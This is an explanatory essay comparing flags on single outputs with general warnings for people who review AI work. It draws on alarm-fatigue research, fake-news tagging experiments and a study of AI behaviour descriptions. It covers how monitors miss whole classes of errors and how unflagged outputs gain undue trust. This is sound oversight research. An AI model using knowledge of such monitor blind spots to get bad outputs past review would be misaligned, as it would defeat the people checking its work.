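# Flags on Single Outputs versus General Warnings for Reviewers of AI

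## How flags and general warnings direct a reviewer's attention

Per-instance flags and general warnings both direct a reviewer's attention when checking an AI system's work. A per-instance flag marks one output or action as possibly wrong or harmful, as when a translation program underlines a sentence as doubtful. A general warning covers a whole system or a class of its outputs without marking any single item, as when the program's maker prints a notice that it often mistranslates legal terms.

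A reviewer, or overseer, is a person or AI system that checks outputs and has the power to reject or correct them. There are many outputs, few of them are bad, and the reviewer has time to examine only some. Software is a current example. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, who work on automated code review at OpenAI, argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that AI systems soon come to write more code than people can oversee thoroughly, and that nobody can assume these systems are trustworthy.

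An overseer's review budget is the number of outputs they can examine properly in a given time, and the base rate is the share of all outputs that are bad. An overseer who can examine every output has little need of flags or warnings. If they can examine only three outputs in a hundred, and one in two hundred is bad, finding the bad ones depends almost entirely on choosing the right three to examine.

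### Forms between a flag and a warning

A very general warning, such as a line under a chat window that the AI can make mistakes, gives the reviewer no reason to open one output before another. A warning can direct attention if it names a class of outputs that the reviewer can recognise, such as short texts or answers about drug doses. Software can also show a warning only where it applies, for example by placing a notice about legal terms only beside sentences that contain one. This looks like a flag on the screen, but the software has only recognised the class and has not checked the sentence for errors.

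Some flags are a plain yes or no, while others are graded. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe "likelihood alarm systems", which indicate how probable a problem is, as helpful to people who have no other information. A flag can come from a monitor, which is a system separate from the one it watches, or from the AI itself as a self-report. Here, "flagger" means either source.

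### Measuring a flagger

The usual tools for judging a flagger come from signal detection theory, a theory from the psychology of perception that describes how well an observer picks out a signal from noise. If a flagger scores every output for suspicion, bad outputs tend to score higher than good ones, but the two ranges overlap, so no cutoff separates them cleanly. A low cutoff catches more of the bad outputs but also flags more of the good ones. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, note that the best cutoff depends on how much the user minds each kind of error, and that designers have little guidance beyond assuming that both matter equally. Missed bad outputs and false alarms seldom matter equally in aviation, health care and the process industries. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*,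 explain that designers in these fields usually set the cutoff very low to miss as little as possible, and that most of the resulting alarms are false.

Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that get a flag. The false positive rate is the share of good outputs that get one. Neither figure answers the question in front of a reviewer who is looking at a flag, which is how likely the flag is to be right. That is precision, the share of flagged outputs that are in fact bad:

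precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the proportion of all outputs that are both bad and flagged. The denominator is that proportion plus the proportion that are good but flagged. When bad outputs are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false flags than true ones, because there are so many good outputs.

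Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, uses this arithmetic to explain why developers and operators of threat detectors disagree about how good the detectors are. In her hypothetical example, a cargo scanner examines 10,100 items, 100 of which hold explosives. Its developers are satisfied with its 90% sensitivity and 5% false positive rate, but its operators get 90 true alarms and 500 false ones, so an alarm is right about 15% of the time. If half the items held explosives, the same scanner's alarms would be right about 95% of the time.

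### A worked example

If 50 of 10,000 outputs are bad, a flagger with the same sensitivity and false positive rate as the cargo scanner would flag 45 of the bad outputs and about 498 of the 9,950 good ones. Only 8.3% of its roughly 543 flags would be correct.

Suppose someone has also studied the system and found that 30 of the 50 bad outputs fall in a recognisable class of 1,000 outputs, such as answers that cite court cases. They issue a general warning about that class. The reviewer can open 300 outputs, and we assume for now that they catch every bad one they open.

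A reviewer who opens 300 outputs at random finds 1.5 bad ones on average, because 0.5% of all outputs are bad. If the reviewer picks the 300 from the class the warning covers, where 3% are bad, they find 9 on average. If they pick from the flagged outputs, they find about 25.

The flags do much better than the warning, but that advantage depends on how accurate this flagger is. A rule that marked every member of the class would also be a flagger, with a sensitivity of 60% (30 of 50), a false positive rate of just under 10% (970 of 9,950) and a precision of 3%. The flagger in the example is much more accurate than that rule. If its false positive rate rose to about 15%, its precision would also drop to 3%, and the reviewer would do as well with the warning.

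The reviewer can also use flags and the general warning together. If the flagger works equally well inside the class and outside it, about 76 of its flags fall inside, and 27 of those are right. A reviewer who checks these first and then uses the remaining reviews on other flags finds about 36 bad outputs instead of 25. Cazares recommends a similar arrangement for cargo, in which a cheap scanner decides which items go on to an expensive one. The second scanner checks only the 590 items that set off the first. Threats are fifteen times as common among these items as before the first scan, and 81% of the second scanner's alarms are right. This arrangement misses 12 explosives instead of 10.

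Knowing how the outputs rank by suspicion helps even more. In the textbook version of signal detection, the scores of good and bad outputs form two bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, the 300 outputs scored highest by the flagger in the example would include about 42 of the 50 bad ones. A yes-or-no flag hides this ranking, so a reviewer who can read only 300 of the 543 flagged outputs can't pick out the most suspicious and would find considerably fewer bad ones.

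### When the flagger has a blind spot

A flagger may rarely or never mark some kinds of error, although we have assumed so far that every bad output is equally likely to be flagged. For example, a program that checks each figure in an answer against its source will pass an answer that has correct figures but omits the one study that contradicts them.

Suppose 20 of the 50 bad outputs are of a kind that the flagger never marks. It still marks 27 of the other 30, along with the same 498 good outputs, so its precision falls to about 5%. With 300 reviews, the reviewer now finds about 15 bad outputs, none of them among those 20. Even with enough reviews to check every flag, the reviewer would find 27 bad outputs and still none of the 20. Testing might not reveal the problem, because a developer who tried the flagger only on the 30 familiar errors would report a sensitivity of 90%, when it is 54%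 over all 50.

Now suppose a general warning places the 20 in a class of 500 outputs. A reviewer who uses the whole budget on that class finds 12 of them.

That is fewer than the 15 from the flags, so a reviewer who counts every error equally would stay with the flags. Splitting the budget evenly between the flags and the warning finds about eight familiar errors and six hidden ones. This is roughly two fewer overall than the flags alone would find, but it is worthwhile if the hidden errors do more damage. Someone must first know that the hidden kind exists, though, and they cannot learn that from the flags. Random checks could reveal it, but slowly, since 300 checks find on average 0.6 of the 20 hidden errors.

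### Acting on alarms and relaxing without them

The perfect reviewer opens whatever the flags or the warning point to until the budget runs out. People are less consistent, and their behaviour depends partly on the opinion they have formed of the flagger. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not acting when none does. For someone checking AI outputs, compliance means opening a flagged output and taking the flag seriously, and reliance means letting unflagged outputs through.

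In principle, compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on the share of unflagged outputs that are good. When errors are rare, a high share is a weak reason to relax. In the first version of the worked example, 99.95% of unflagged outputs are good, but the share would be 99.5% even if the flagger never raised a flag. The same caution applies where Cazares tells operators that they can rest assured about cargo that sets off no alarm, because 99% of the cargo would be harmless even with the scanner switched off.

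OpenAI runs AI review on all its internal code changes, and in a talk on that system, Trębacz listed over-reliance by developers among the new risks. Researchers who study news labels call a related tendency the implied truth effect, in which people trust unflagged items more because other items carry flags.

Researchers dispute whether the two responses stay separate in practice. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students held a drifting target in place with a joystick while they watched a gauge for failures. One group had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, one had an alarm that missed 32 of 40 failures, and one had no alarm. Students with the false alarms took 1.9 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.9 seconds in the group with misses and 0.8 seconds in the group with no alarm. They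 also steered worse while the alarm was silent. That alarm never missed a failure, so they could have focused on steering until it sounded, but they evidently kept checking the gauge. Misses reduced reliance but left the response to alarms intact. Each group had only eight students.

A larger experiment found the same asymmetry. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) asked 60 students to spot the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each one. When 75% of the red cues were right, students made no measurable use of the green cues, although 90% of those were right. When 95% of the red cues were right, students did use the green ones. In every condition, they would have scored better by always following the cues. Manzey and colleagues, however, saw no clear sign in their four experiments that false alarms weakened reliance.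 If false alarms do weaken it, false flags take up a reviewer's time and also draw attention back to outputs that the flagger had rightly passed.

### The cry wolf effect

People who have heard many false alarms may respond to the next one slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect. In hospitals, the broader decline in attention caused by many poor alerts is called alert fatigue. Cazares recounts a 1987 newspaper report about a warship off Bahrain where someone had turned off an audible radar alarm because the beeping bothered him. The operator was looking away when an incoming Iraqi jet appeared on the screen, and the attack killed 37 sailors.

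Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. For about 90% of the students, the share of alarms they answered roughly matched the share that were true. This is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, answering every alarm is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time.

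Manzey and colleagues studied how people respond to an alarm when they can check whether it is right. Across their four experiments, 256 people worked in a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm warned of faulty containers while they also did arithmetic. The alarm was equally good at distinguishing faulty containers from sound ones in every group. Only the base rate of faults changed, so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were right, depending on the group.

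In the first experiment, participants could not verify the alarms. In the group where only 10% of alarms were right, participants answered about 16% of them by the second half of the session. Of the 35 people in groups where half the alarms or fewer were right, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. The researchers point out that ignoring such alarms was rational because it maximised correct decisions and left more time for arithmetic.

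The second experiment added a button that showed the true state of the container but took people away from the other task for about eight seconds. The cry wolf effect almost vanished. Even where 90% of alarms were false, people checked nearly all of them, and they made the right decision on 98% of alarms. The checking reduced how much arithmetic they got done. The groups with the less reliable alarms completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Lengthening each check to 14 seconds in the third experiment changed little. But when people had a third task to do, those whose alarms were right 10% of the time again ignored most of them, and three of the twelve ignored more than 90%.

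Like the participants in the later experiments, a reviewer of AI outputs can usually check a flag if they take the time. The flags in the worked example have 8.3% precision, slightly worse than the worst alarms in the plant. These results suggest that reviewers can keep paying attention to such flags while their workload is moderate, but can stop when other work piles up. However, the participants were students in short sessions, and people who review flags all day may respond differently.

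Early experience with alerts also seems to matter. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) put 80 drivers in a simulator that announced approaching ambulances and police cars. Drivers whose first alert was false held up the next real emergency vehicle by 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true. By the third alert, when every driver had received one false alert and one true one, the difference had disappeared.

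The clearest study that did not find a cry wolf effect looked at working air traffic controllers. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 495 alerts of a possible mid-air conflict. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond. They left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that these were true alerts. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, also reports that aircraft did not lose safe separation more often where false alerts were more common.

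Two features of that setting probably helped. More than half the alerts were true, a precision that few flaggers reach when errors are rare. The controllers were also already watching the traffic and had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A reviewer who has time to read only 300 of 10,000 outputs has no such independent view of the other 9,700.

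## News headlines: a direct test of both methods

Facebook has tried both methods on false news. In December 2016 it introduced a per-instance flag, a "Disputed" tag on stories that fact-checkers had debunked. In April 2017 it added a general warning by showing users tips at the top of their feeds for spotting false news. *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, by Clayton, Blair and colleagues, tested versions of both in a single experiment, which allows a direct comparison.

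### Tags and a warning on the same headlines

In May 2017, Clayton and colleagues recruited 2,994 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned them to seven groups of about 400 to 470. Six groups saw headlines, three after a general warning and three without one. In each set of three, one group saw headlines with no tags, one saw headlines with "Disputed" tags and one saw headlines with "Rated false" tags. The seventh group judged the accuracy of the headlines' claims without seeing the headlines.

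The warning imitated Facebook's message, telling people about misleading articles and advising them on how to identify false information. Everyone outside the seventh group then rated nine political headlines laid out as Facebook posts, with no publisher's name. Three were true, including one that said the Senate had confirmed Neil Gorsuch to the Supreme Court. Six were false, three of them favourable to Donald Trump and three unfavourable. One claimed that Trump had sent his own plane to pick up 200 stranded Marines, and another that he had plagiarised *Bee Movie* in his inaugural speech. In the tag groups, four of the six false headlines, chosen at random, carried a line naming the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. The other two had no tag, because fact-checkers on a real platform cannot check every false story.

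Participants rated each headline from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). False headlines averaged 1.96 among people who saw neither a warning nor tags. The general warning lowered this to 1.90, the "Disputed" tag to 1.73 and the "Rated false" tag to 1.62. People with no warning or tags rated false headlines somewhat or very accurate 29% of the time, compared with 19% for headlines tagged "Disputed" and 16% for those tagged "Rated false".

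The table shows the effect of each message on its own, estimated with a regression that adjusts for differences between headlines. Figures marked with an asterisk are too small to distinguish from zero.

| Message | False headlines it applied to | Untagged false headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | (applied to all) | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags | −0.24 | +0.02* | +0.06* |
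| "Rated false" tags | −0.34 | +0.04* | +0.03* |

The tags reduced belief in false headlines three to four times as much as the warning did, and they did not measurably reduce belief in true ones. The warning lowered belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones, so people became more doubtful in general without getting better at telling the two apart. Clayton and colleagues compare this to the "tainted truth" effect in eyewitness research, where witnesses reject more true details after a warning about misinformation.

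The harm would be greater in an ordinary news feed. Two-thirds of the headlines in the experiment were false. If only one headline in a hundred is false, a warning with these effects lowers readers' belief in that one a little and their belief in each of the other 99 by slightly more.

The warning did not make people more alert to the tags, although Clayton and colleagues had expected it to. The "Disputed" tag lowered belief by 0.20 among people who had seen the warning and by 0.24 among those who had not. The "Rated false" tag lowered it by 0.31 and 0.34, respectively. Both differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the tag mattered more than the warning because people saw it immediately before they answered, while the warning had come earlier.

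The tags may, however, have limited the warning's harm. Among people who also saw "Rated false" tags, the warning did not lower belief in true headlines (estimated effect +0.02, compared with −0.12 among people who saw no tags). The pattern was similar with "Disputed" tags, but that result could be due to chance. Perhaps people who can see which items are suspect have less reason to doubt the rest.

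The size of these effects depends on the setting. An earlier experiment found that "Disputed" tags cut acceptance of false headlines by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 10 points here. Clayton and colleagues asked people to judge a series of political claims before showing them the headlines, and they think this may have made participants more wary. Neither tag measurably changed how willing people said they were to share a false story, although 80% of answers were already "not at all likely".

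### Why untagged headlines gain credibility

Clayton and colleagues left two false headlines untagged, partly to find out whether tagging some stories makes others look more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this in two experiments in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They first showed that a perfectly rational reader would find untagged stories more believable when others are tagged.

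In the model, a reader estimates how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it, and how often fact-checkers make mistakes. Suppose the reader sees 100 headlines, believes that half are true, and thinks that fact-checkers have examined one in five and never err. The fact-checkers will have tagged ten of the 50 false headlines, leaving 90 untagged headlines, of which 50 are true. An untagged headline therefore has about a 56% chance of being true, up from 50%.

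In general, let t be the share of headlines that are true, c the share that fact-checkers examine, and e the share of examined headlines that they get wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives:

chance that an untagged headline is true = t(1 − ce) / [t(1 − ce) + (1 − t)(1 − c(1 − e))]

The numerator counts the untagged true headlines, and the second part of the denominator counts the untagged false ones. As long as fact-checkers are right more often than wrong, they tag a larger share of the false headlines than of the true ones, so an untagged headline is more likely to be true. If the checkers in the example are wrong one time in ten, the chance rises to 54% instead of 56%. If they make no mistakes but examine three-quarters of all headlines, it rises to 80%.

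This reasoning is correct on average, since untagged headlines are true more often. But the 40 false headlines that nobody examined gain as much credibility as the 50 true ones.

The model also suggests a remedy. If the fact-checkers in the example also mark the true headlines they examine, they tag ten false headlines and verify ten true ones. Of the 80 that remain, 40 are true. An unmarked headline is now one that nobody has checked, and the chance that it is true goes back to 50%.

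### Testing the implied truth effect

Pennycook and colleagues tested the first prediction on 5,271 people from Mechanical Turk, who rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no tags, and the other saw half of the false headlines tagged as disputed by third-party fact-checkers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tags lowered belief in tagged headlines by 0.032 and raised belief in untagged ones by 0.011. The rise was about the same for untagged true and false headlines.

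Both effects were small, perhaps because many people missed the tag or did not understand it. When the researchers asked some of the participants who had seen tags what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

In the second study, 1,568 people who were willing to share political content on social media said which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. The tags were now hard to miss, with "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The researchers told everyone that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines and explained what the labels and their absence meant. One group saw no labels. A second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third saw those labels plus "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

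People who saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. In the group that saw only "FALSE" labels, the figure was 16.1% for labelled false headlines and 36.2% for unlabelled ones. This group was also more willing to share true headlines, none of which were labelled (44.5%, compared with 40.9% in the group that saw no labels). Participants had good grounds for inferring that an unlabelled headline was probably true, since 16 of the 20 they saw were.

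Adding "TRUE" labels removed the effect, as the model predicted. People would consider sharing 26.9% of the unlabelled false headlines, slightly fewer than with no labels. The share who thought that unlabelled headlines had passed a check fell from 38.3% to 16.0%. But people also became less willing to share unlabelled true headlines.

Clayton and colleagues could not have detected an effect as small as the one in the first study. A rise of 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1 equals about 0.03 on their four-point scale. Their estimates of 0.02 and 0.04 are close to that, but the margin of error was roughly ±0.1. Each person in their tag groups saw only two untagged false headlines, and the researchers had to leave out any that appeared before the first tag. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so reducing it to 0.03 would have taken about ten times as many people.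 Their results are therefore compatible with an implied truth effect of the size that Pennycook and colleagues found, but also with no effect.

A small effect can matter if it applies to many items. Suppose each tag lowers belief in one false headline by three units but raises belief in each untagged one by one unit in total, however many tags there are. If fact-checkers tag a quarter of the false headlines, the gains and losses cancel out. If they tag fewer, average belief in false news goes up. Based on the sharing figures from the second study, the break-even point is about a third, the same threshold that Pennycook and colleagues give. They add that the effect on untagged headlines may be weaker where people believe that fact-checkers examine only a few headlines.

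Two features of fact-checking make the problem worse. First, it is slow. According to a leaked email from 2017, Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it, and in the meantime the story could benefit from tags on others. Second, fact-checkers usually tag only blatant falsehoods, so a story that arranges real events in a misleading way gets no tag and may seem more credible beside tagged stories.

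### Warnings about the reader's own reasoning

Clayton and colleagues call their tags "specific warnings" and cite earlier evidence that specific warnings work better than general ones. That evidence comes from *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010), which uses the term differently. Its specific warning explained a mistake that readers were likely to make, but did not mark any item as false.

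The mistake is the "continued influence effect", in which people keep using information after learning that it was wrong. Ecker and colleagues gave 125 psychology students 14 short messages about a minibus crash. The fourth message described the passengers as elderly people on their way back to a nursing home. For four of the five groups, the eleventh message retracted this. After a 15-minute break, the students answered questions such as why the rescuers had found it hard to get the passengers out. The researchers counted the answers that relied on the passengers being old.

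Students who never saw a correction gave an average of 5.06 such answers, and those who saw only the correction gave 4.04, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group averaged 3.36 after first reading a general warning that the media sometimes fail to check facts. A fourth group averaged 2.12 after first reading the specific warning, which described the continued influence effect and gave examples, including people who still believed that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction. The last group averaged 2.22 with no warning, but their correction said that the passengers were actually a college hockey team returning from a victory party.

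The specific warning clearly helped. The general warning had a measurable benefit only among students who remembered the correction. Students who read the specific warning remembered the other facts of the story as well as everyone else and wrote answers of similar length, so they had not simply become more cautious. Each group had only 25 students, so the exact differences are uncertain. In a second experiment, 42 students received both the specific warning and the information about the hockey team. They relied on the false information in only 1.04 answers on average, but 17 of them still did so at least once.

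This is a third kind of message, alongside flags on single items and warnings about a source. It could be useful to a reviewer who reads an AI's output and only later sees a flag on it. The flag then works like a correction, and it may not undo conclusions the reviewer has already drawn from the output.

### More doubt or better judgment

The general warning in Clayton and colleagues' experiment made people more sceptical but no better at separating true headlines from false ones. In signal detection terms, only their cutoff moved. Such warnings are cheap, and governments and social media companies often use them, as *Debriefing works* points out in its review of methods, so it is worth knowing whether a better warning would improve judgment.

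*Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025) compared two sets of tips. Its 1,012 participants saw 20 real headlines with real photographs and 20 false headlines with AI-generated images. One group first read general advice, such as to be sceptical and to notice when a story stirs up strong feelings. Another first read how to recognise an AI-generated image, for example by looking for hands with too many fingers, garbled text, or a sharp subject against a blurred background. A third group read no tips. Neither set of tips marked any particular headline, so both were general warnings, but the second described features to look for.

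On a scale from 0 to 10, the general tips lowered belief in false headlines by 0.51 and in real ones by 0.48. The specific tips lowered belief in false headlines by 0.73 and in real ones by 0.50. Only the specific tips measurably improved people's ability to tell the two apart, and the improvement was slight. The typical gap between a person's average ratings of real and false headlines was 0.7 points with the specific tips and 0.5 with none. People who had read the specific tips also spent about 12 seconds on each headline, compared with 10 or 11 in the other groups. Specific tips can become outdated, since advice to count fingers helps only while image generators get hands wrong.

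Longer training, such as "inoculation", may do more. Inoculation teaches people manipulation techniques before they meet them, often through a game or a short video. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell misinformation from reliable information. A message that doesn't flag individual items can therefore improve judgment, provided it teaches people something they can use.

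Adding doubt alone is a poor aim, because readers already tend to doubt too much. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined data from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, and found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. They conclude that raising belief in true news would help more than lowering belief in false news. A general warning of the kind Clayton and colleagues tested lowers belief in true news.

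Research on conspiracy theories also supports using messages about particular claims. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis of 56 samples with 27,996 people, found that attempts to reduce such beliefs had an average effect of only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Some attempts did much better than others. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, checking specific details such as dates and numbers tended to work better than encouraging general scepticism.

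### Readers who follow tags and readers who ignore them

All the tags in these headline experiments were correct. Horne and Nevo (2025) ran three other experiments with 1,313 people, reported in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, and found that participants relied on warning labels to decide which news to trust even when the labels were mistaken. Horne and Nevo argue that this habit is sensible when people write the labels and mostly get them right. It becomes riskier if software with a higher error rate writes them instead.

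Labels could slow the spread of misinformation even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, according to a meta-analysis described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology conducted the analysis, which covered 21 studies and 14,133 adults.

Strong existing beliefs are a bigger obstacle. In *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, 1,078 Americans rated four posts in which Trump falsely claimed that fraud had cost him the 2020 election. Some saw the posts with Twitter's "disputed" tags, which did not reduce belief among Trump voters. Those who knew the most about politics found the posts somewhat more truthful with tags, but the researchers advise caution about this result because the sample included only 290 Trump voters.

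Political loyalty alone does not explain the failure. Clayton and colleagues found that tags worked about as well on stories that suited people's politics as on stories that did not. In Pennycook and colleagues' first study, tags worked about twice as well on such stories as on those that did not suit people's politics. Most people had probably never seen the stories in these studies before. By the time of the election experiment, though, Trump voters had heard the fraud claims many times, and many had made up their minds.

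### What carries over to professional reviewers

The biggest difference between these participants and people who check AI outputs for a living is the flags they see. Clayton and colleagues' tags covered four of the six false headlines (67% sensitivity) and no true ones (100% precision), so the best response was to believe them. The flags in the earlier worked example were right only 8.3% of the time, so a reviewer who rejected every flagged output would discard about eleven good outputs for each bad one.

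Another difference is that a "Rated false" tag reports the result of a completed check, while a monitor's flag usually means the reviewer still has to do one. Participants in the headline experiments rated what they saw without checking it. The drop in acceptance from 29% to 16% therefore shows how far people trust a verdict, but it does not predict how many errors a reviewer would find by opening flagged outputs. In Manzey and colleagues' study, participants could check the alarms, and they investigated nearly all of them even when 90% were false.

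A news reader who grows more doubtful loses some true beliefs, while a reviewer with time to check could confirm that a good output is good and would lose only the time. But a reviewer with a fixed budget for checking gains nothing from becoming equally suspicious of everything. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a warning for reviewers should name a feature they can recognise, although the study's participants judged headlines and had no budget to allocate.

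The implied truth effect seems likely to carry over to reviewers of AI, because the argument for it depends only on people being unsure what a missing flag means, not on anything specific to news or politics. Reviewers may make a similar inference from general warnings, and rely more on outputs that fall outside the weaknesses described.

If a monitor examines only some outputs, the remedy from the second study applies. The software can mark the outputs that the monitor examined and passed, so that reviewers do not mistake an unexamined output for a safe one. The mark would add no information if the monitor examines everything, because every unflagged output would carry it.

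Such a mark could mislead if there is a kind of error the monitor never flags, because outputs with that error would carry the mark too. A more useful mark would state what the monitor checked, for instance that the figures match their source, so the reviewer knows what is still unchecked.

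## Telling people where an AI tends to fail

A general warning can direct a reviewer's attention only if it names something the reviewer can recognise. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested warnings of this kind, which they call "behavior descriptions", on people who worked alongside an AI. A behavior description gives details of how an AI performs on a particular group of inputs. Their examples include a notice that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time and a notice that a photo-captioning program often describes mountain climbing as skiing. Neither notice explains why the AI makes the mistake, so a developer can write one after testing the AI, without understanding how it works inside.

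Cabrera and colleagues argue that developers who know about such a pattern often can't practically fix it. Retraining a neural network to remove one failure can cause others, and the extra training examples may be expensive or hard to find. A description of the pattern helps people work with the flawed version in the meantime.

### Three tasks and a mock AI

The researchers recruited 225 Americans through Mechanical Turk and assigned 25 to each combination of three tasks and three conditions. The first task was to decide whether a hotel review was genuine or came from someone who had never stayed there. The second was to sort satellite images into ten types of scene, and the third was to sort photographs of birds into ten species. Some participants worked without AI. Others saw an AI's answer for each item, after the researchers told them the AI was 90% accurate. The rest saw the same answers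 along with behavior descriptions.

The AI was a mock-up whose error rate the researchers controlled. Each participant labelled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items (95%). The other ten items came from two weak groups of five, and the AI was right on two items in one group (40%) and one in the other (20%). In the review task, the weak groups were reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the satellite task, one group was clouds and glaciers, and the other was meadows and golf courses. In the bird task, one was two species of wren, and the other was two species of woodpecker. Over all 30 items, the AI's true accuracy was 73%, not 90%.

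A description appeared beside each of the ten items in the weak groups. In the review task, it gave the AI's accuracy for that type of review. In the other two tasks, it gave how often the AI confused the two classes. The descriptions therefore fall between a general warning and a flag. The wording was the same for every item in a group, whether or not the AI had got that item wrong, but participants did not have to remember the warning or work out when it applied.

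Treated as flags, the descriptions marked seven of the AI's eight errors and three of its 22 correct answers, for a sensitivity of 88% and a precision of 70%. A warning about a class of outputs will usually be less precise when errors are rare. In the earlier worked example, only 3% of the outputs in the class were bad.

The table compares people who saw descriptions with the other two groups. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points.

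| Task | Overall accuracy, compared with no AI | Overall accuracy, compared with AI alone | Accuracy in the weak groups, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Higher by 6 to 22 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | Higher by 0 to 16 | No significant difference | Higher for woodpeckers only |

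People given both the AI and the descriptions did better than people working without AI in two of the three tasks, but adding the descriptions to the AI did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any task. The experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The comparison was also biased towards the descriptions, because people with the AI alone were given only the false figure of 90%.

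In the satellite task, people working alone were right about 90% of the time, and those with AI caught its errors without prompting. In the review task, people working alone were right 56% of the time, little better than guessing. Descriptions and AI together raised this to about 70%, still below the 73% they would have scored by accepting all of the AI's answers. The bird task was the only one in which people with descriptions did better than both the AI and people working alone.

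### Correcting errors and trusting the rest

Descriptions measurably helped people correct the AI in only one of its weak groups, the woodpeckers. People working alone could tell a red-bellied woodpecker from a red-headed one fairly well. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse, apparently because they accepted its mistakes. Those who also saw the description did significantly better than that second group. The description prompted them to use an ability they already had rather than teaching them anything about woodpeckers.

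The rest of the improvement over working without AI came largely from the 20 ordinary items. In the review task, people with the AI alone scored roughly 14 points higher on these items than people without AI, and people who also had the descriptions scored roughly 21 points higher. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people who see an AI's errors confined to a few well-defined groups find it more dependable elsewhere and follow it more. This resembles the implied truth effect, except that the warning applies to a class of items instead of a single headline. The explanation is tentative, because the researchers report no significant difference between the two AI groups on ordinary items.

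Extra trust did no harm in this experiment because the AI was right on 95% of the items without descriptions. A real system may also have a weak group that nobody has found. On woodpeckers, people who saw the AI's answers without a description did worse than people who had no AI at all, which suggests the same would happen with an undiscovered weak group. If descriptions of other weaknesses made people more willing to accept the remaining answers, people would catch even fewer of the errors in that group.

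After the task, participants rated how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was and how likely they were to use it again. The descriptions did not significantly change any of these ratings. Asking reviewers how much they trust a system may therefore be a poor way to find out whether a description has changed their decisions.

### What makes a description useful

Cabrera and colleagues designed their descriptions to meet three conditions drawn from earlier research. A description should be actionable, so that people can decide whether to reject the AI's answer and what to replace it with. It should be simple, because people find it easier to work with an AI whose errors are easy to define, and because too much detail about a model can make them worse at spotting its mistakes. To avoid alert fatigue, it should also be significant, covering only behaviour that is common or has serious consequences.

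The researchers think the descriptions in the review task did not meet the first condition. Someone who reads that the AI is usually wrong about short reviews still does not know whether a particular short review is genuine, and has to rely on their own weak judgment. The woodpecker description was more useful because it narrowed the choice to two species that people could tell apart by looking again.

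Still, the review descriptions contained enough information to act on. With only two possible answers, reversing the answer of an AI that is right 20% of the time gives the correct answer 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer in both weak groups and accepted it everywhere else would have labelled 26 of the 30 reviews correctly, or 87%. Participants labelled about 70% correctly, so they evidently did not do this. An instruction to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than a percentage, but the experiment did not include one.

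A description may help a professional reviewer even if it does not supply the right answer. If a hotel website's staff can look up whether the author of a review ever booked a room, they only need to know that short reviews deserve a check. The participants could not check, and they had to label all 30 items. The experiment therefore tested whether descriptions help people judge an item, not whether they help people choose which items to check.

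### Disclaimers on chatbots

Chat windows often carry a notice that the AI can make mistakes. The notice is simple, but people can't act on it because it doesn't specify any kind of mistake.

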